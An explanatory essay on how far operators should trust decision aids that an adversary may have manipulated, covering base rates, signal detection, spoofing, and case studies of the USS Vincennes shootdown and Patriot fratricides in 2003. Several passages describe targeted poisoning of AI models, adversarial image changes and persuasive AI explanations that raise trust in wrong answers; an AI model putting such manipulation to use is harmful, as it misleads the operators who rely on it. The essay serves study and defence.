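# How far operators should trust decision aids that an adversary may have manipulated

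## What is calibrated trust, and what changes when an adversary may control the aid?

A decision aid is a system that classifies, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include the cockpit alarm that warns of high ground and the software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. The operator is the person who receives the output and decides whether to act on it. All such aids make mistakes, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how far operators should trust them. Far fewer have asked how the answer changes when somebody may be causing the mistakes on purpose. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use it. Their search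 began with keywords and may have missed some, but such papers are clearly rare.

An airline crew is flying over mountains at night when an alarm warns of terrain ahead and tells the pilots to pull up. They have perhaps a minute to respond. Ignoring a true alarm would kill everyone aboard, but a sudden climb in response to a false one may put the aircraft in the path of another. Pilots used to hear this warning mostly in simulators and real emergencies. *Aircraft Fake Signals Increasing* (Pudhari News, July 2026) reported that false warnings had become frequent in airliner cockpits and linked them to GPS spoofing, the sending of false satellite-navigation signals that a receiver accepts as real. Someone who sends such signals may want the crew to believe the alarm and climb, or may want crews to hear so many false alarms that they ignore a true one.

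### Trust and use

In *Trust in automation*, the standard review of the subject, Lee and See distinguish trusting an aid from using it. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For a decision aid, that attitude amounts to the operator's expectation that the output is right. Whether the operator acts on the output also depends on workload, self-confidence and available time. A pilot may trust an automatic system but lack the seconds needed to engage it, or doubt an alarm but obey it because obeying takes little effort. An experiment in which people follow wrong advice therefore does not by itself show that they trusted it.

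Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which are now the usual terms. Lee and See trace both to a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities, may lead to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The extreme form of disuse is blanket rejection, in which the operator ignores the aid or switches it off even where its output is still informative.

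Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates better automation from worse, and from temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The situation matters most when an adversary is present, because an aid that is right 99 times in 100 over a year may be wrong nearly every time during the ten minutes in which somebody feeds it false signals. An operator who relies on the yearly figure during those ten minutes overtrusts the aid.

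Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* also names two ways an operator can follow an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is holding back while it is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation, but researchers on alarms mostly follow Meyer's narrower sense.) Each can go wrong in its own way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect direction from the automation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. An adversary needs a false alarm to cause an error of commission, and needs to keep a true alarm from sounding to cause an error of omission.

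As operators experience errors, false alarms should in principle reduce their compliance, and missed threats should reduce their reliance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that research findings are mixed on how separate these effects are, with false alarms also reducing reliance in some experiments.

### Why most alarms about a rare threat are false

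An alarm's hit rate is the share of real threats that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Wickens and Colcombe report counts from two experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect aid warned them of aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alert threshold was higher in the first experiment than in the second. The first two columns of figures below come from these experiments, and the third describes an invented aid that is far better than the aid in either experiment but watches for something rare.

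| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Excellent aid, rare threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, alarm (hit) | 36 | 42 | 99 |
| Threat, silence (miss) | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| No threat, alarm (false alarm) | 10 | 16 | 999 |
| No threat, silence | 24 | 18 | 98,901 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 91% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 29% | 47% | 1% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 78% | 72% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold caught six more conflicts and caused six more false alarms, but it barely changed the aid's ability to tell a conflict from a harmless pass. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the criterion, which is how readily the aid raises an alarm in either case. Sensitivity is usually measured by d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that alarms are as frequent without a conflict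 as with one. For the two real aids, d′ is about 1.3 and 1.4. The criterion is measured by c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a lower c means that the aid raises alarms more readily. It is about −0.1 for the higher threshold and −0.6 for the lower. The same two measures apply to a person who must tell good advice from bad. Someone who rejects more bad advice after a warning may have become better at spotting it, or may be rejecting more advice of both kinds.

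In the experiments, more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. Real threats are rarely that common, and the third column shows how this affects an invented aid that catches 99 of 100 threats and gives false alarms in only 1% of harmless cases. With 99,900 harmless cases, that 1% produces 999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true. In general, if p is the proportion of cases that are threats (the base rate), h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]. When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most alarms are false.

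Working alarms commonly give mostly false warnings when danger is rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that this happens even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds, and that operators often respond to such alarms slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reach the same result for cars. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts. Designers worsen the problem when they set a low threshold to avoid misses and ignore the base rate, which Parasuraman and Riley consider a frequent cause of disuse.

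An operator with calibrated trust in the invented aid should trust its alarms modestly and its silences almost completely. Someone who hears that the aid is "99% accurate" and gives every alarm 99% belief overtrusts it badly. Someone who learns that ten alarms in eleven are false and stops listening undertrusts it, since each alarm still raises the probability of a threat from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. That probability is high enough to justify climbing away from a possible mountain, but far too low to justify firing a missile. When the aid is silent, it is wrong only about once in 99,000 cases.

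Where false alarms are already routine, an adversary can cause one more without attracting attention. A crew cannot tell from a single false alarm whether noise or interference caused it. Attacks are also rare in most settings, so a detector built to warn of tampering would have the same base-rate problem as the alarm it protects.

### Where manipulation can enter

Manipulation is deliberate interference with an aid's inputs, workings, display or explanations to change what the operator does. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes this from inaccuracy caused by poor design. It defines an "integrity violation" as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants.

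The adversary may leave the aid itself alone and change only what its sensors receive. Jamming blocks a signal, while spoofing substitutes a false one. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that an attacker could forge the text messages that pilots and aviation authorities exchange, for example to send a fake cancellation of a flight's clearance. NIST gives the example of AI image classifiers that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs after small changes to the picture.

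An attacker with access to the model or its training data can plant an error before the aid enters service. NIST describes targeted poisoning, which aims to make a model fail on a few chosen cases. An aid poisoned this way could do well in routine tests, because they are unlikely to contain those cases.

An adversary can also mislead operators through the display. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, consider an attacker who lowers an aid's accuracy while the screen continues to show the old signs of reliability. They built a computer model of operators who search aerial images for a target and choose between two helpers, an automated one that answers instantly but is right only 70% of the time, and a human who is always right but takes five seconds. The screen can show how old the automated helper's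 data are and how many sensors supplied them. Interference that breaks the link between those cues and the aid's real accuracy does the most harm to operators who check the cues conscientiously.

The last factor is the explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI model's answers with persuasive explanations. When participants said they based their judgement on the explanation, their average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones.

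Operators are probably less likely to notice an attack on the display or the explanation than a false signal at the sensor, because they use the display and the explanation to judge whether they can trust the rest of the aid.

### How deliberate error differs from accidental error

If two aids each erred once in a thousand cases, one through random faults and the other because an adversary made it err, an operator who treated them alike because of their equal error rates would make a serious mistake. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes probabilistic uncertainty, which chance causes, from strategic uncertainty, which an interested opponent causes, and shows that the best way to divide a limited defensive budget differs between the two.

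One reason is that the adversary chooses when to attack. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least some figure p. A patient attacker sets p high, waits longer and succeeds more often. Suppose the chance of a false output getting past an operator varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from day to day, depending on fatigue and workload. Random faults would get past half the time. An attacker who can observe conditions and waits for a chance of at least 0.8 would succeed nine times in ten, after waiting five days on average. Brown and Cox were writing about terrorism, and few attackers can judge an operator's state so well, but even a rough idea of when the crew is busy would help. In a simulation of people working with an AI adviser, Fan and Yuan's group found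 in 2025 that a few well-timed attacks could be more effective than frequent ones.

Errors can also affect several sources at once. If two instruments each err independently in one case out of a hundred, both are wrong together only once in ten thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. But a cockpit's terrain alarm and moving map may both take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. One spoofed signal then corrupts both, and their agreement is no evidence of where the aircraft is relative to the terrain. The crew needs an independent channel, a second source of evidence that the same attack or fault cannot corrupt. Accidental faults can also have a common cause, and engineers look for such causes, but an adversary looks for them too, in order to exploit them.

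The third difference is that past performance becomes weaker evidence of how the aid will perform next. After a thousand correct outputs in a row, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about three in a thousand, provided that the next case comes from the same process as the others. An adversary breaks that condition, for example by leaving the aid alone until the stakes are high. A good record may even help the attack because, as Fan and colleagues argue, people check less carefully after a run of accurate advice and can then miss a serious error. Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Ordinarily an operator can infer one from another. Once an adversary controls the output, past performance and the designers' good intentions may both be genuine and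 still have no bearing on the next case.

An example from Brown and Cox shows how a correct probability can mislead a defender. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender who reasons from those figures is certain the attacker will choose B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, 40% of the time they will learn that it wouldn't and switch to A. Under the casualty figures Brown and Cox assume, defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. The defender's percentages were correct but didn't account for what the attacker learned later. An aid's published error rate has the same limitation for its operator.

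A suspect aid can still be useful. Lebiere and colleagues expect that an adversary will usually manage only a limited number of attacks, and conspicuous errors are partly self-defeating because people who notice them stop following the aid. The output may therefore still be sound on most occasions. An operator who rejects all of it loses the sound output too, and helps any adversary whose aim is to deprive the operator of a working alarm.

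The best-known accidents in this field involved no tampering. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although its sensor data were correct, and in 2003 the Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. Kahn and colleagues treat Patriot as a case of bias towards the system and Aegis, the combat system aboard Vincennes, as one of bias towards the human. These cases don't show how an opponent would time an attack, but they are good evidence about operators, who face much the same task whatever caused the error. They have little time to judge an output that may be wrong, and they may or may not manage to check it against other evidence. Trained crews have shown both biases without any tampering, so a crew's failure under attack does not by itself prove that the attack caused it.

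## What went wrong aboard USS Vincennes, where the sensor data were correct?

The cruiser USS Vincennes patrolled the Persian Gulf in 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq. Its Aegis system uses radar and computers and can track several hundred ships and aircraft at once, but the crew must work out what type each aircraft is. Aegis records its data on tape, along with the buttons that operators press at many of the consoles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments.

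### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

In late June Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield on the Strait of Hormuz that military aircraft and airliners share. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July the crew of a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on them. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT.

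Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a regular service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing instruction that covered everything flying out of Iran.

The crew then queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a radio signal draws a coded reply from an aircraft. Both airliners and military aircraft send Mode III replies, but only military aircraft send Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout. But the ship's identification supervisor was using a control unit that picks up replies from one chosen distance, and had set this "range gate" on Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds the supervisor had the airliner selected on the screen while the unit was still picking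 up replies from the airfield. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, and the unit received a Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's intelligence linked its code to Iranian F-14s. At about 06:50 the supervisor announced an F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew followed the battle. At 06:51 Vincennes told the task force commander that it would shoot down an approaching F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander had no data link to check the report, and agreed on condition that the ship gave a warning first. One officer jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft.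 Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at about 10,000 feet without answering the warnings, and Rogers held his fire. The altitudes he received were correct up to 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's progress, began to report that it was descending, when it was at about 12,000 feet and climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

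### What Aegis held, what the screens showed and what people said

The tapes show no Mode II reply from Flight 655 and no descent. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

Some of those data were hard to see. Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens that showed positions, courses and speeds on a flat map but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on small read-outs at individual consoles. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to look down and compare successive numbers, and Rogers said he left the read-outs to operators with better training. Crowe later suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The crew's mistaken conclusion, however, was easy to see because an operator had tagged the aircraft's symbol "F-14". The screen also showed the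 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, which probably reinforced Rogers's view that it was odd for an airliner to be three or four miles off the centre.

The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the reports of descent as fact without checking them. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had worked with and thought reliable. Rogers had made his best air-defence officer his adviser and left a less experienced one to coordinate the operators. Crist thought this change had removed a second check on what the operators were saying.

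The bias towards the human that Kahn and colleagues see in this case does not have to mean that anyone distrusted Aegis. The adviser's testimony reads more like trust in colleagues than doubt about the system's altitude data, and someone who has just heard the altitude from a trusted colleague has little reason to look it up.

### Why did the crew believe that the aircraft was descending?

The gap between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he attributed the reports of descent to "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously makes the incoming evidence fit it. The coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an attacking F-14. He worried that the gunfight would distract the officers, repeated his warnings whenever the circuit was free and was shouting by the end. Fogarty also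 allowed that the coordinator may have read out the range, which was falling, and that others may have mistaken it for the altitude.

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) shows how contested this diagnosis was. Rogers quoted the Navy's medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people at separate consoles would all misperceive the data in the same way. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were listening to one another. One of them reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet but also said his console had no altitude read-out. Some of the crew may have been remembering what they saw after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, its altitude as it fell 33 seconds after the impact.

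The rival explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the system merged the two reports under the second number. A few minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the shared network, now assigned to a US Navy aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the head of the Navy's history office, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data. The results supported the track-number explanation, and Dotterway concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty supposed.

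Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion from the reuse of 4474. The investigation's timeline gives the reused track a speed of 448 knots, which matches the 445 to 450 that crew members remembered. The airliner never flew much faster than 385. The timing fits such confusion less well. After the change, the timeline shows only one operator selecting 4474, for five seconds, and the system dropped the number about 40 seconds later, apparently before Rogers heard of any descent. But the tapes do not cover the consoles of Rogers and his two senior officers, so nobody can say whether one of them called up the wrong aircraft.

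If confusion over track numbers was to blame, operators read correct data about the wrong aircraft, and the fault lay partly in software that better procurement might have caught. Operators may instead have misread or ignored correct data about the airliner because of what they expected to see. The two problems could also have worked together, since someone who expects a diving fighter is unlikely to question a reading that shows one.

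### What the attack on USS Stark had taught the Navy

An earlier attack had shaped the crew's expectations. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. Stark never fired a weapon. According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, in the copy released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the officers on watch tracked the approaching aircraft on radar but assumed it would fly harmlessly past, and prepared to collect data for a routine report. This assumption was based on experience, as Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

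Crowe wrote that commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that a captain did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first and that protecting the ship was an "unambiguous responsibility". Yet Sharp had found that the old rules already allowed Stark to defend itself. The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that, within days of the attack, an American admiral in the Gulf said the rules had not changed, but US warships were now being told to "defend yourselves". So the Navy probably changed what it expected of its captains more than what it permitted. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded Stark's captain and weapons officer and that both would leave the service. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the considerations behind Rogers's decision to fire.

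In signal detection terms, the Navy had lowered its criterion for treating an aircraft as hostile without improving its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell hostile aircraft from innocent ones. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for identifying aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Lowering the criterion alone makes another attack like the one on USS Stark less likely, but it also makes the crew more likely to shoot at an innocent aircraft.

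### Evidence that an attacker could copy

Crowe did not think the errors aboard Vincennes had changed the outcome. He argued that the lack of a Mode II reply would have meant little even if Rogers had known of it, because an attacker could send a civil code, or none, as camouflage. He made a similar argument about the aircraft being in an airway, since an attacker would probably fly there if it confused the target. He also thought the reports of descent were unlikely to have been decisive, whereas Crist thought they might have been pivotal.

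The crew had reasoned similarly. According to Cox, the air-defence coordinator knew of the aircraft's Mode III reply but still accepted the Mode II reply, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no F-14 radar signals, but he also knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

These suspicions had some basis. Standing orders for the region described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that it would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally. US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and sometimes follow airline routes, and Iraqi aircraft had followed such routes on their way to attack ships. But the Iranian fighters that threatened US ships in April 1988 had sent no IFF replies. In the month before the shootdown, US ships challenged 150 aircraft, and only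 two were airliners, although more than a thousand airline flights crossed the region each week. The crews could evidently recognise most airliners without a challenge, presumably from the same routes, codes and altitudes that Crowe considered easy to fake.

Evidence that an aircraft is civilian becomes weaker only to the extent that attackers copy it. Suppose that every airliner sends a civil code and that half of all attackers do too. The code then still halves the odds that an aircraft is hostile. It becomes useless as evidence only if every attacker sends one, and even then it does not suggest that the aircraft is hostile. Operators are therefore justified in heavily discounting such evidence when it is easy to copy and the opponent is likely to copy it. The civil code and the airway were easy to copy, but the record of Iranian behaviour was mixed.

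The same reasoning applies to signs of hostility, which an innocent aircraft may produce by accident. Most of what the crew observed had an explanation on either side:

| Observation | If an attacker | If Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil IFF code | Disguise | Bandar Abbas tower had assigned it |
| Position inside an airway | Disguise, or chance, as airways covered half the Gulf | Normal route to Dubai |
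| No answer to warnings | Intent to attack | Crew probably not listening to the distress frequency |
| No radar signals | Fighter with its radar off | Weather radar hard to detect from the ship's position |
| Course towards the ship | Attack run | Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre line |
| Steady climb | Possible, but awkward for an attack | On the way to its assigned 14,000 feet |

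Crowe counted the unanswered warnings among Rogers's main problems, but the lack of a reply was poor evidence of hostile intent. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency, and the briefing for newly arrived ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four, on the civil distress frequency, did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had turned as a US warship directed and narrowly missed another airliner.

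The crew and Crowe discounted signs of an airliner because an attacker might imitate them, but gave nearly full weight to signs of an attack that an airliner might show innocently. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". But his own argument implied that neither the code nor the route could have proved it was an airliner. Bandar Abbas had ten civil flights scheduled that day, and any of them could have come under the same suspicion if it had flown towards the ship without answering.

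### What could still have cleared the aircraft

The climb was the best available evidence that the aircraft was not hostile, because an attacker can copy a civil code without any disadvantage, but a steady climb would have made some kinds of attack harder. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. To drop unguided bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within about two miles of the ship, and climbing past 12,000 feet is a poor way to start that attack. The climb did not rule out an attack, though. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack, and a missile such as the Maverick, which Iran was thought capable of fitting to the F-14, has a range of up to 13 miles.

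The tactical information coordinator made a second IFF query, which returned only the Mode III reply. Iranian fighters could send both modes, so this did not rule out an F-14, but it was a good reason to ask where the earlier Mode II reply had come from. The obvious next step would have been to move the range gate out to the aircraft.

Other checks failed for more ordinary reasons. The crew consulted an airline schedule, but the flight was late, the room was dark and the schedule used a different time zone. Air traffic controllers could have identified the aircraft, but each US ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies. Crews kept it on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more.

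USS Sides had the most valuable independent evidence, from its own radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft and seen no reaction, although a fighter would probably have reacted. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. According to a U.S. Naval Institute case study, he also reflected afterwards that the contact had not behaved like a combat aircraft. In his more limited testimony to Fogarty, he said he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of how close it would pass to his own ship and what an F-14 could do against ships. Neither consideration shows that it was an airliner. One of his crew did identify it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. Another recalled that he and a colleague had reported this to an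 officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Carlson was right about Aegis, whose data were excellent. His mistake was to assume that the people aboard Vincennes were using them.

### Reasonable conduct or a crisis of the captain's own making?

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. Rogers had less than four minutes from first hearing of the aircraft to deciding to fire, and spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger. Crowe added that nobody can recheck every report during combat, so a captain has to rely on his team. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner take off into it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration.

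Rogers's critics also fault his conduct before the shootdown. Cox writes that he had repeatedly pressed for a more active role, taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. The ten rounds fired ahead of the helicopter were probably a warning. Crowe told the press that Vincennes was in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong. Film shot aboard shows cheering and confusion. Other captains in the area thought that Rogers's aggression had got him into trouble. Roberts reports that a 1992 *Newsweek* investigation alleged a cover-up of an overeager captain and a panicked crew. Nothing on the tapes or in the testimony supports the belief, held by many Iranians, that the Navy shot the airliner down deliberately.

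Psychologists who had read the official report told Congress that predictable failures of judgement under stress had contributed to the disaster. Rogers rejected that diagnosis, even though stress had helped to excuse his crew. A medical team that had spent three days with the crew found them fit for combat, but this is weak evidence about the day itself, because people who are healthy a month later may still have misread a screen under fire.

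Fogarty's verdict mainly concerns the last few minutes, while the critics mostly ask why the captain had so little time. Both can be right, because a captain who seeks out a gunfight beneath an airway leaves himself little time to check anything but may still act reasonably on what he hears. But the check that mattered most would have taken the adviser a second or two, and he had at least 20 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

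## What went wrong with Patriot in 2003, where the system was mistaken?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's air-defence system, Patriot, produced wrong data and its crews acted on it, whereas the Vincennes crew had not used the correct data their system held. Patriot classified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and its batteries shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. After the first loss, some commanders no longer wanted the system to fire by itself, but the precaution they took did not prevent the second.

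### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the screens. Its computers use an object's speed, altitude and path to classify it as an aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile, and display a matching symbol. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

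In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is an ordinary decision aid, and it does not fire unless the operator approves. In automatic mode, the operator can only veto, so the missile launches if the operator is unsure and does nothing. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch to automatic as "trading" control, because the computer takes over the engagement instead of helping with it. The paper reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Patriot's modes correspond roughly to the scale's fifth and sixth steps, so moving up one step means that an operator's hesitation no longer prevents a shot.

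Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's algorithms were too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) for those conditions, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

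That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile left them too little time to work through each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot afterward, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot's reputation probably exceeded its performance. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), President George H. W. Bush credited it with shooting down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional panel later concluded that it had shot down no more than four of 47.

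In 2003 the Army prepared for heavy missile attacks that did not come. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, if the system mistook more than about one flight in 4,500 for a missile, most of its missile warnings would be false, even if it recognised every real missile. The Board estimated that, with some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be expected to happen.

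### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend from about 18,000 feet, a nearby Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

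Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of its flight profile. The criteria in its computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing IFF reply also counted towards the classification. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the airmen could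 follow them only if they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure affecting the whole IFF set would have disabled Mode 1 too.

Two aids failed at once, in opposite ways. The airmen relied on the silence of a cockpit warning that should have sounded, and the soldiers complied with a false alarm. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes early rumours that the Tornado's dead crew were at fault. It also describes later news accounts that they had not switched on their IFF, which the inquiry ruled out.

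The missing reply was already one of the reasons for the symbol, so it couldn't confirm the symbol, though to the soldiers it must have seemed to. It was also weak evidence, because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by ten. But if friendly flights outnumber missiles by thousands to one, a friendly aircraft is still far more likely. Only the flight profile could have made a missile the more likely explanation, and the criteria for it were too loose.

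Better evidence existed outside the control station, but the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably also have worked, since Patriot was likely to reclassify the Tornado once its path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

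The British inquiry describes a crew that decided to fire, whereas Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's faith in automatic mode. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Hawley also argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Operators who approve every symbol the computer displays add no judgement of their own.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

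On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover and left the system in automatic mode, and that the radar had misidentified the aircraft as an enemy. With the crew under cover, probably nobody could have used the veto.

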